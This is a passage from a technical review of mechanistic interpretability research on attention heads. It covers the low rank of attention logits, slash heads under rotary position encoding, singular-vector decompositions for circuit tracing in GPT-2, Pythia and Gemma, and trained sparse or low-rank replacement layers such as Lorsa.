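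The causal mask raises the effective rank. Averaged over three models, five components account for 89% of the squared size of the full table but only 76% for the visible half. With twenty components, the shares are 98% and 92%. The hidden cells are presumably set to zero, which creates a diagonal edge that is hard to build from a few column-times-row patterns. A low-rank table can have any values in the hidden cells, so the figures for the visible half overstate the rank that attention needs.

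Longer texts also reduce the share of the top 20 components, though only slightly over the lengths that Lee tested, from 98% at 256 tokens to 96% at 512 and 1,024. Current models read far longer texts, for which the evidence is less direct because it concerns how well the right tokens can be found using compressed keys.

### Whether each text needs its own directions

Lee argues that the leading directions change with every context, so no fixed projection can exploit the low rank. *ShadowKV* supports the claim that the directions change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys of different texts did not strongly share a low-rank subspace, but the keys of a text and its continuation did.

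Directions estimated from one set of text can be useful on other text. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) fitted one projection to keys from a general corpus and used it to choose which blocks of text Qwen3.5-4B should attend to. With 32 of the 256 key dimensions, the model kept most of its accuracy at retrieving several items from a long context. Zhang likewise estimated directions from one kind of text and applied them to another. In all nine combinations of fiction, non-fiction and code, the method based on queries and keys found more of the top tokens than the one based on keys alone, and it kept this lead in contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

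These findings are compatible if each text uses about ten directions from a larger shared pool. A fixed projection must cover the whole pool, so it needs more dimensions than a projection fitted to a single text. The fixed projection must still be fitted to data, because projections derived from the weights alone did much worse.

### A diagonal model of attention

Li and Yao also find that a few directions dominate the logits. In GPT-2, the logits' stable rank and entropy effective rank stayed moderate as texts grew longer, instead of rising in proportion to length. Li and Yao did not subtract each row's mean, so part of this result may come from row constants, which softmax ignores.

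Li and Yao also plotted the singular values for one text in GPT-2 and one image in a vision transformer, and marked a group of large values above a lower bulk. They placed the boundary at the largest relative gap in the upper half of the values. This rule would produce a boundary in almost any spectrum, so the plots are only illustrations. Li and Yao acknowledge that a smooth decline in the singular values could produce equally low ranks.

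Their theory replaces each table of logits with a diagonal table that has the same singular values. In a text of n tokens without a causal mask, a token whose diagonal logit is s then gives itself a weight of

exp(s) / (exp(s) + n − 1)

A token's attention weight on itself is one half when s is close to log n, which is 6.9 for 1,024 tokens. Tokens with much larger s attend almost wholly to themselves, and tokens with much smaller s attend evenly to all tokens. If k tokens are in the first group and k is small compared with n, the matrix of attention weights has k + 1 singular values close to 1, and the rest are close to 0. The additional singular value comes from the even average that all the remaining tokens share.

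Li and Yao justify the replacement on the grounds that the singular vectors are oriented, in one respect, like those of random rotations. They note that this resemblance is necessary for random orientation but does not prove it. Even truly random orientation would not justify a diagonal table, because randomly oriented logits average to zero.

The match with real attention is mixed. Li and Yao compared the sorted singular values of the real and the modelled attention weights in GPT-2. Their distance measure averages the differences over all the singular values. Its median fell from 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. In the vision transformer, the layer medians were between 0.04 and 0.10. But most singular values are near zero in both the real and the modelled weights, so this average barely reflects differences in the few large ones. The ranks in GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens differ widely.

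| | Real attention weights | Diagonal model |
|---|---|---|
| Median stable rank | 1.18 | 27.5 |
| Median entropy effective rank | 314 | 95 |

Attention sinks probably explain much of the difference in stable rank. When most tokens attend to the first one, nearly all the weight in the attention matrix is in one column, which produces one very large singular value. The diagonal model cannot produce this pattern, because each strong direction in it makes one token attend to itself. Stable rank also varies between heads, and in a typical GPT-2 layer the highest was about four times the lowest.

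### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

In some heads, each token attends mainly to the token a fixed number of places back, so a plot of the attention weights shows a slash. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head if, for some Δ from 0 to 4, it gave at least 10% of its attention to the token Δ places back, on average over 500 texts of 6,000 tokens.

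The queries and keys of the slash heads are close to rank one before position encoding. In each model, a single component accounted for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both, on average over these heads. The queries and keys of other heads had much higher ranks. So did the slash heads' weights and incoming token vectors, so the near-rank-one form again comes from how the weights and token vectors align.

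Cheng and colleagues traced the cause of this pattern in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all the token embeddings have a similar component along one direction, and the query and key weights of these heads amplify it. In Qwen2.5, which adds a constant bias vector to every query and key, the researchers attribute the pattern to large biases.

If all queries are nearly the same vector, and so are all keys, their content cannot determine which token a head attends to. The differences must come from the rotation by position, called rotary position encoding (RoPE). It turns the coordinates in pairs, and pair l turns by an angle θ_l for each step in position. Leaving out the constant scale, the logit becomes

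Z[i,j] = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

where the strengths A_l and the phases φ_l are almost the same for every pair of tokens. The logit therefore depends only on the distance i − j. At some distances many of the cosines peak together, and the head attends there.

Two tests support this explanation. On texts of random tokens, most of the slash heads kept more than half of their average attention at distance Δ. The slash weakened most when Cheng and colleagues left some of the fast-turning pairs unrotated, and least when they removed slow-turning pairs. They also prove that gradient descent produces a slash head in a simplified two-layer transformer if the embeddings share a direction and the rates θ_l meet a condition that makes the cosines add up to a spike.

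Position encoding can also raise the rank of the logits. A cosine of θ_l(i − j) + φ_l is a sum of two column-times-row patterns, as in the example of tokens on a circle, so each pair of coordinates can add 2 to the rank. A head with 64 pairs can turn rank-one queries and keys into a table of rank 128, the maximum for its width. *SALS* (2025) measured a similar effect on the keys of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where capturing 90% of the variance took more components after the rotation than before it.

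The effective rank of the logits is a poor guide to how simple a head is, because a slash head follows a simple rule, yet approximating its logits can take many components. For the four models that use RoPE, Lee measured the logits after the rotation but computed M without it, so the two columns in the first table do not describe exactly the same operation.

### How few tokens receive most of the attention

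The attention weights are much more concentrated than the logits. In the LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee shows, the first token's logit is 6.1 above the row mean. If the other 255 tokens had equal logits, the first would receive 64% of the attention. With the same gap in a text of 4,096 tokens, it would receive only 10%, so concentration should be reported together with text length.

In slash heads, a weight of 10% on one token is large for a text of thousands of tokens, but it leaves up to 90% for the other tokens. Cheng and colleagues also found slashes at distances above 1,000, with average weights of around 0.001, only a few times what uniform attention would give.

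A token can matter a great deal to attention even if it contributes very little to the variance of the keys. When Zhang estimated the leading directions from 4,096 tokens instead of 512, the compressed keys kept the attention sink among the selected tokens in only 34% to 47% of cases, down from 87% to 99%. With a context of 32,000 tokens, the model's perplexity rose from 14.2 to 64.3. Always including the first four tokens removed the problem. The sink is one key among thousands, so it has little influence on directions chosen to fit the average token.

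### The search for a sparse plus low-rank sum

No study in the literature search separated the attention logits of a trained language model into a sparse and a low-rank part. Lee came closest, by comparing the two structures as alternatives. For logits from three models, 20 singular components accounted for 98% of the squared size, while the 20 largest entries in each row accounted for 54%. Lee concludes that the logits are low-rank and not sparse. However, they could still be the sum of a low-rank matrix and a small sparse one.

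The logit matrix Z has rank at most d_h, the width of the head. If Z is exactly the sum of a matrix L of rank r and a sparse matrix S, then S has rank at most d_h + r. With d_h = 64 and r = 10, that is at most 74, however long the text is. A separate exception for each of 1,000 tokens, such as a raised diagonal, has rank 1,000, so it cannot be S. A single raised column could be S, but it has rank one, so it could equally belong to L. The next-token theorem avoids this limit by assuming that the model is at least as wide as its vocabulary.

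Attention logits could still be approximately the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Robust principal component analysis, a standard way to look for such a sum, writes a matrix as L + S while keeping the nuclear norm of L and the sum of the absolute entries of S small. In *SALAAD*, Ma, Bal and colleagues (2026) applied it to the weight matrices of two LLaMA models, in both the attention and feed-forward layers. They defined effective rank strictly, as the number of components needed to reach 99.9% of the sum of the singular values.

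| Weights | Effective rank of L, as a share of the maximum | Zeros in S |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B, ordinary training | 48% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, ordinary training | 55% | 82% |
| 1B model trained to have both parts, as recovered | 25% | 97% |
| The same model, true values | 23% | 94% |

The method recovered the low-rank and sparse parts fairly accurately in the model built with them. In the ordinary models, it found neither a clearly low-rank part nor a very sparse one. Ma and colleagues conclude that standard training does not lead weights towards this form. The result is only indirectly relevant to attention logits, because logits also depend on the token vectors, which are the main source of their low rank. Nobody appears to have run the same analysis on the logits, although it would need only a trained model and some text.

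Some methods for faster attention combine low-rank and sparse parts, but they apply this to the attention weights after softmax, not to the logits. Scatterbrain (2021) adds a sparse correction to a low-rank estimate of the weights. Sparse-Linear Attention (2025) computes the most important weights exactly and handles many of the others with a low-rank formula that needs less computation.

Softmax can make attention weights close to the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix even when the logits have no sparse part. For small logits Z, exp(Z) is close to 1 + Z, which has rank at most d_h + 1. This approximation is poor for the few large logits, but a sparse matrix can correct those entries. Softmax then divides each row by its sum, which changes neither the rank of the low-rank matrix nor the zeros of the sparse one.

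## Reading an attention head through its singular vectors

Measurements of whole logit tables show how many patterns a head combines on a text, but not why the head gives a particular token a high score. Splitting the key-query matrix M into its singular components turns every attention logit into a sum of d_h terms. In several small models, only a few of these terms matter when a head attends strongly to a token. It is less certain that the corresponding components are natural units of the model's computation.

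### One attention logit as a sum

The singular value decomposition of M is

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

with at most d_h terms. Here u_k and v_k are directions in the residual stream, and they depend only on the weights. The singular vectors of a logit table Z, in contrast, are patterns over the tokens of one text. Substituting the sum into the formula for an attention logit gives

Z[i,j] = (1/√d_h) Σ_k (x_i·u_k) σ_k (v_k·x_j)

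Each term is the product of the singular value, the component of token i's vector along u_k (the query side) and the component of token j's vector along v_k (the key side). A term is large only if both components are large.

For example, take a head with d_h = 8 and leave out the division by √d_h.

| Component | Query match | Singular value | Key match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
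| 2 | −0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4.20 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.0 | −0.16 |

Components 3 and 6 account for the entire logit of 12, because the other six products add up to zero. Component 1 has the largest singular value but contributes almost nothing, since neither token's vector points along its directions. The effective rank of M at 90% is 7, so a logit can come from two components even when the matrix's weight is spread across many.

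A large term does not always affect the attention weight. If every visible token had a key match of 1.4 with component 6, that component would add 4.2 to every logit in the row, which would not change the softmax output. Component 3 alone would then account for the head's higher attention weight on token j.

### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this sum to GPT-2 small, whose heads have d_h = 64. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model must name the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used 256 prompts and studied a head only when it gave more than half of its attention to a single token. They left out attention to the first token, the usual attention sink.

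To separate the terms that matter from the rest, they discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. In the example above, this rule discards six terms and keeps components 3 and 6. In GPT-2 it usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The counts were also small on 256 short passages of unrelated text.

The number of components a head used varied with its function. Head 4.11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero), which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. Head 8.6, which helps suppress the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the same token, used a broad set, as we would expect if it compares whole token vectors.

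A small count is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution and their total was one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest would already add up to that total. The rule also works on the raw logit, so it can keep terms that are the same for every token in the row.

A head's repeated use of the same components is harder to attribute to chance. Franco and Crovella used it to trace a circuit, a set of model parts that together carry out a task. They started from a head that attends strongly to one token and took the directions u_k and v_k of the terms they had kept. They then projected the output of every earlier head onto these directions to estimate how much each head contributed to the score. They kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70% of the total and repeated the procedure from each of those heads.

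The trace started from three heads that copy names to the output and kept only the most frequent links, which produced a graph of 21 heads. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2022) had identified a circuit for the same task, and 16 of its heads could have appeared in the graph. Eleven did, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. A trace that used the full token vectors instead of the selected directions missed most of the known heads. These results show that the selected directions carry relevant information, but not that they have a causal effect.

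Franco and Crovella tested for a causal effect by removing or doubling the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the selected directions. Removing it usually reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between two next-token logits, and doubling it usually increased that preference. These interventions changed the token vectors very little, with cosine similarity before and after generally above 0.999.

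They made the same changes with randomly chosen singular vectors of the same head. This comparison is lenient because they drew the random vectors from those the rule had discarded, which we would expect to matter less whether or not singular vectors are natural units.

Changing a head's attention also may not change the model's answer in the expected way. In some tests on head 9.6, removing the selected part of its input lowered the attention score but improved the model's answer. Other heads may compensate for such changes, so effects on attention and on the answer need separate measurements.

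### Why singular vectors might match features

The sum is most useful for interpretation if each u_k and v_k matches a feature. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when this happens, using a toy model whose features are directly visible. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths. One term in the training loss penalizes errors in recovering the strengths from the token, which discourages overlap between features. The other trains an attention head to reproduce a prescribed attention pattern, in which chosen pairs of features raise the target logit.

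In the simplest run, the model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and one pair of features determined the attention. After training, M had a single large singular value, whose left singular vector matched the query feature and whose right singular vector matched the key feature. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 chosen pairs matched singular vectors. In a run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target logit aligned first, and the features became orthogonal to one another during training.

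A theorem covers the case of one pair with fixed features. Let x_1 be the query feature and y_1 the key feature, and let Σ_X be the sum of x xᵀ over all the query features, with Σ_Y defined in the same way for the key features. The loss then has a unique minimum, at which M has rank one and its singular vectors point along

u_1 ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x_1  and  v_1 ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1

The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to a row of logits is the only change that leaves the softmax output the same. At the minimum, the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input, so the head's logits and the target logits can differ only by a constant in each row. The queries and the differences between keys together cover every direction, so M must equal the matrix that generated the target.

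That matrix already has rank one and the singular vectors named in the theorem. The result therefore shows that a head can recover this structure from its attention pattern, but it does not show that next-token training would create the structure, because a head in a language model has no target pattern to copy.

When features overlap, the inverse matrices in the formula make the singular vector the best detector of a feature, which differs from the feature's own direction. For example, suppose the only two query features are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹ x_1 is (1, −0.75), which has a cosine of 0.8 with x_1 and is perpendicular to x_2, so this component of the head responds to x_1 but not to x_2.

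### Conditions for a match

The singular vectors exactly equal the features if the features are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly over all directions. Σ_X and Σ_Y are then multiples of the identity matrix. A second theorem allows small departures from this condition, measured by a number that is zero for isotropic features. If this number is 0.1 for both queries and keys, the theorem guarantees only that the singular vectors lie within about 52 degrees of the features, and above about 0.11 it gives no guarantee.

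Real features are much less even. Franco and colleagues used directions learned by sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for GPT-2's features and measured unevenness between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.) In toy runs with fixed features over the same range, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. The theorem does not cover features this uneven, so the case for alignment in real models depends on these toy runs.

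The singular vectors of a matrix are orthogonal, so several pairs can match them at once only if the pairs' features are nearly orthogonal. In the toy model, the penalty for overlapping features makes them so. Franco and colleagues prove a version of this for two pairs, with M fixed and the first pair already matching. If the second key feature can become orthogonal to the first without raising the attention loss, it is orthogonal at the minimum. In a language model, other factors may keep related features close together, and the theorem does not account for them.

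There must also be no more than d_h pairs for each to have its own component. Franco and colleagues trained heads of width 5 on up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest target logits still had a component each, while the remaining pairs shared the one with the smallest singular value. As a result, the head could match a query feature from one of these remaining pairs with a key feature from another.

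### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms of the sum should be large. To remove row constants, they used the relative logit, a token's logit minus the mean logit of the other visible tokens. It splits into singular components in the same way, with x_j replaced by its difference from the average of the other visible tokens.

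The sparsity measure is the square of the terms' mean absolute value, divided by their mean square. This ratio is 1 if all the terms have the same absolute value and 1/64 if only one of 64 is non-zero. For the eight terms in the earlier example, it is 0.32.

In Pythia-160M, heads that earlier work had linked to the name task were tested on one prompt at checkpoints from the whole of training. The ratio fell during training, so the sums became sparser. By the end, one to four components were typically enough to match or exceed the relative logit. Some Pythia heads showed no strong sparsity. In GPT-2, the number of components needed was also small in most cases over 128 prompts.

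Franco and colleagues used two findings to rule out the possibility that a few large singular values produced this result. First, some of the largest terms belonged to components with the smallest singular values. Second, when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the ratio no longer fell. The result therefore depends on how the trained weights are oriented relative to the tokens.

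This control replaces M with a different matrix, so it does not test whether the singular vectors are the best way to split the original one. The simplest of the many other splits multiplies the query and key coordinate by coordinate, which also gives d_h terms that add up to q_i·k_j. Comparing the singular vectors with such splits would be a more direct test.

This study's evidence about language models is correlational. Alignment predicts sparse sums, but sparse sums can also arise without alignment, for instance if a component matches an average direction that many tokens share. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

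### Several functions in one head

If the components are separate channels, one head could use them for different purposes. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for these purposes in GPT-2 small. They assigned a number between 0 and 1 to every singular component of the key-query matrices, the value-output matrices and the feed-forward layers. They then trained these numbers so that as many as possible became zero while the model's predictions stayed close to the original.

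| Task | Components removed | KL divergence from the original | Same prediction as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gendered pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

The removal is less drastic than the percentages suggest, because the removed components in the value-output and feed-forward matrices still received activations from an altered prompt, which gave later layers a realistic input. The percentages also cover all the matrices together, not attention logits alone. On the task of choosing a later year, the reduced model matched the original model's prediction only a third of the time.

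For attention, the most informative case is head 9.6, which Wang and colleagues had described as copying names. Ahmad and colleagues found several patterns among its components:

- Component 1 gives the first token of the text a far higher score than any other token.
- Component 7 separates names from actions, with an average of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- Component 28 gives high scores to names, often higher at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at the second.

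The first component looks like an attention sink, and the researchers found a similar one in head 10.0. This fits the suggestion that part of the dominant pattern in logit tables is an offset for the first token. So the component with the largest singular value may be the least informative about what a head does with names.

These descriptions are correlational. They come from scores on prompts with a fixed structure, in which names differ from verbs in position as well as meaning. The trained mask is a kind of intervention, and it kept the predictions closer to the original than keeping the largest or randomly chosen components did. But it changes thousands of components at once, so it does not isolate the effect of component 7 or 28. Ahmad and colleagues also made the model switch between "he" and "she" by changing single components of the value-output matrices, which affect what a head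 writes, not which tokens it attends to.

### Nearly equal singular values

The main objection to reading a head this way is that its singular vectors may not be unique or stable. If two singular values are equal, rotating u_1 and u_2 by some angle in their plane, and v_1 and v_2 by the same angle, gives another valid decomposition of the same matrix. If the two values are only nearly equal, the decomposition is unique up to sign, but a very small change in the weights can rotate these vectors a long way.

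A two-by-two matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries rotates them by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. In general, how far the singular vectors can rotate depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values.

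The rotation also affects how sparse a logit looks. Suppose both tokens point along the first axis, with length 1. Before the change, the logit is a single term of 1.01. Afterwards it is still 1.01, but it is the sum of two terms, 0.74 and 0.27. A researcher would count one feature pair before the change and perhaps two after it, although the head treats these tokens the same way.

Real key-query matrices have a fairly flat spectrum, so this problem is likely to be common. With 64 singular values between zero and the largest, the average gap between neighbours is at most 1.6% of the largest value, and with 128 it is at most 0.8%. Continued training or a different random seed could easily change the weights by more than that.

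If two orthogonal feature pairs have equal strength, M contains x_1 y_1ᵀ + x_2 y_2ᵀ, and the decomposition can return any rotation of the two. The toy experiments by Franco and colleagues mostly avoided this because the pairs had clearly different target logits, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15, which kept the singular values apart. Even so, one run with four pairs and a head of width 4 gave a cosine of only 0.24 for two of the pairs. A swap or rotation of two components could explain this, but the narrow head may have caused it in another way.

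One reply is that the sums are sparse on actual prompts, which suggests that the small gaps between singular values do pick out useful directions, at least in the heads that the researchers examined. If the singular vectors within a group of nearly equal values had an arbitrary orientation, a single pair of features would usually spread over many of them, and the sums would not be sparse. Another reply is that the space spanned by a whole group is stable if its values are far from all the others, even when the individual vectors are not, so conclusions about groups of components are safer than conclusions about single ones.

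The second reply is that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing that it is unique. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, built a tracing method, ACC++, around this kind of intervention. It splits each token vector into the outputs of the earlier parts of the model, then splits each output along an attention head's singular vectors. Each pairing of a model part and a singular vector is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by estimated effect on one attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.

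Because the method recalculates softmax after each removal, it accounts for the other tokens in the row. It also handles models with rotary position encoding by applying the rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single key-query matrix. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, a trace contained 215 links on average, compared with 7,086 for the researchers' earlier method. On the three tasks they tested, most signals used only one singular direction.

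The method keeps selecting signals until the attention weight has fallen far enough, so their causal effect on attention is true by construction. The empirical finding is that so few signals are needed. Because the selection is greedy, another set of signals might work as well. The result also does not show whether a signal is a natural unit or only a direction that overlaps with one. In separate tests, Franco and colleagues removed groups of signals during the name task, which often measurably affected the model's answers.

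They also asked whether the signals have a recognisable meaning. They had a language model write a short description of each signal from the token pairs that activated it most, then tested whether a language-model judge could use the description to tell such pairs from random ones.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals examined | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Median accuracy of the judge | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
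| Signals that passed a significance test | 63% | 50% | 31% |

For comparison, the accuracy for sparse autoencoder features was 0.76 in an earlier study. Passing the test means only that a description works better than chance. The share is lowest in the largest of the three models, which is a reason for caution about larger ones. These descriptions are correlational even when the signal has a proven effect on attention, because the removal test does not depend on what the description says.

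The components that matter also change with the prompt. In GPT-2, head 9.9 received markedly different signals depending on which of the two names came first. When the right answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer was the first name, the signals were more generic. A list of a head's singular vectors therefore can't explain its behaviour unless the prompt is also taken into account.

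### Finding features by contrasting examples

Another approach starts from a feature and looks for the directions that represent it, without decomposing M. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries together with two kinds of key. The keys of one kind match the query in a chosen property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks for, and the others do not. They average the matrix q kᵀ over each kind and subtract:

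ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matching keys − average of q kᵀ for non-matching keys

If the two kinds of key are otherwise the same on average, their other properties cancel in the difference between the two averages of q kᵀ. Suppose each query and key has two coordinates, one for category and one for order, and each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. For keys of the same category as the query, the average of q kᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For keys of the opposite category, the corner entry is −1. The difference has a single nonzero entry, 2, so it has rank one and its singular vectors lie along the category coordinate.

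The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions for the property in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues define the rank of ΔC as the number of components needed to account for 99% of its squared size. In a toy head with known properties, the method found the right ranks when the properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

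They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One test used heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. The others used prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds a given object. A head can find the right box from its position in the list or from the object's identity. The ranks in the table are for Llama.

| Property | Rank of ΔC |
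|---|---|
| One category, such as fruits or animals | 1 |
| Order of the box in the list | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 |

These are small numbers for a head with 128 dimensions, but a feature such as the identity of an object clearly needs more than one direction. A method that treats each singular vector as a separate feature could split such a feature into several.

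To test for cause, Lee and colleagues swapped only the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the directions they had found. For five categories together, this moved much of the attention, though not all, from a token of the requested category to one of another category. For the boxes, swapping either the order or the object part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had much less effect in the category test and almost none in the box test. This is good causal evidence about attention weights, because the swap leaves the rest of each key unchanged. The tests did not measure the effect on the model's answers.

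It is less clear how much of an attention logit these features explain. A logit is linear in the query, so it splits exactly into a part from the order directions, a part from the object directions and a remainder. Lee and colleagues show this split for one example sentence but give no average over many sentences or heads. In their example, the object part contributes more than the order part, and neither accounts for a visible remainder. When the two sets of directions overlap, the split also depends on which set they remove first, and they remove the order directions first.

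The method avoids the problem of nearly equal singular values in M because it uses M only through the queries and keys. Its interventions exchange whole subspaces, so rotating the singular vectors within a subspace makes no difference. But the researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for, and anything that varies with that property will also appear in ΔC. The chosen property may also differ from the units the head uses. In the toy experiments, the researchers defined a property with several independent coordinates as a single feature, but the trained head handled each coordinate separately.

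## Training sparse and low-rank replacements for attention

The singular-vector methods describe heads produced by ordinary training. Researchers can also impose structure by training a new attention layer, or the whole model, under a limit or penalty that favours sparsity or low rank. Finding that structure afterwards is expected, so the informative results are how much the structure reduces accuracy and whether the new model reaches its answers in the same way as the old one.

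Some of these methods leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, simpler layer to imitate one of its attention layers. Any mismatch between the two layers is an error in the explanation. Other methods retrain the language model itself, producing a new model whose internals may or may not resemble the original's.

### Fitting attention weights instead of logits

An early imitation method, from 2024, used a pair of sparse dictionaries for GPT-2 small. One turned each token's residual-stream vector into a few active query features, and the other into a few active key features. The researchers trained both mainly to reproduce the attention weights, because much of the variation in attention logits disappears in the softmax. Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and another a logit of 0. If the dictionaries predict −5 for the second token, the squared error is 25, but the attention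 weights are still correct to within 0.00005.

A dictionary that fits queries and keys directly uses many of its features to represent such differences. In a brief and untuned comparison, these dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to match attention weights that the new method matched with 2,400. Lee's ten-component approximations matched the logits well but the attention weights poorly.

Each pair of a query feature and a key feature contributes to each head's logit. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million contributions, and a second stage of training set as many as possible to zero. Between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, less than one in a thousand. That fraction overstates the sparsity, because 80% to 95% of the features had stopped activating. If a tenth of the features on each side were still active, only about 690,000 contributions could affect the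 logits, and the second stage removed around 95% of those.

In two heads that earlier work had linked to copying names and suppressing copies, the most active pair had a key feature that responded to names. Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and raised the logit of the start-of-text token in several heads, so it may make heads use that token as an attention sink. Many other features had no clear meaning.

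### A copy of the layer with a penalty on rank

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, describe a more ambitious attempt at Anthropic. They trained a wide layer with many heads to produce the same outputs as one attention layer of a language model, and added a penalty for each head:

(nuclear norm of M × nuclear norm of the value-output matrix)^β,  with β between ½ and 1

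The nuclear norm takes a lot of computation, so they instead penalized the squared sizes of two factors, which has the same effect. The purpose of this penalty was to favor low rank, which weight decay does as a side effect.

The exponent β determines when splitting a head lowers the penalty. Suppose a head carries out two unrelated rules, each of which raises the score of one word when a certain earlier word is present. If each rule has strength 1 in both matrices, both nuclear norms are 2 and the penalty is 4^β. Two separate heads would each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 2, which is lower than 4^β whenever β is above ½.

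An induction head, which finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what followed it, should stay whole. Suppose it compares tokens along four directions and copies along four others, all with strength 1. A single head incurs a penalty of 16^β, or 8 when β is ¾. If four heads each compared along one direction and copied along all four copying directions, their total penalty would be 4 × 4^β, or 11.3 for the same β. The single head has the lower penalty whenever β is below 1.

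Some heads of the replacement layer carried out single rules and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely cause was poor optimisation. The method had many adjustable settings and several possible loss functions, with no clear measure for comparing versions. It was also hard to scale to many heads. They still consider the approach workable, though not easy, and turned to smaller experiments that each isolate one question.

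Jermyn and colleagues used a multitoken transcoder to test whether a single head is the right unit for describing an attention layer. The transcoder describes the layer as a set of features, each of which moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights. When they restricted every feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is moderate evidence that features spread over several heads. But the transcoder reuses the original attention weights, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

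To study that, they trained matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce the attention weights. Each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature, so each pair adds a rank-one matrix to the logits. They had difficulty reducing the normalised squared error to about 0.25 with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not improve it.

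Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of rank-one pairs can reproduce a head's attention, and have moved on to pairs of higher rank. The singular-vector methods did find short sums of rank-one terms, but for single logits where a head attends strongly, which is easier than reproducing all of the head's attention.

### Thousands of heads with one output direction

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler replacement layer called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which has thousands of heads. Each head collects a single number from the tokens it attends to and writes it along one fixed direction. For each token, only the heads with the largest outputs stay active. Training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output, with a fixed limit on active heads instead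 of a sparsity penalty.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate key-query matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each query and key | 64 | 128 |

In Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), "low-rank" refers to each head's value-output matrix, which has rank one, and "sparse" refers to the number of active heads. Neither term describes the attention logits. Queries and keys keep the full width of the original heads, and each group of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads shares one key-query matrix. Each head can attend to any number of tokens.

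One-dimensional queries and keys would have been easier to interpret, but the error rose sharply when He and colleagues reduced the query and key dimension below its original size, even with the total number of parameters held constant. They suggest that matching one token to another takes several dimensions at once, which is consistent with Anthropic's difficulty with rank-one pairs.

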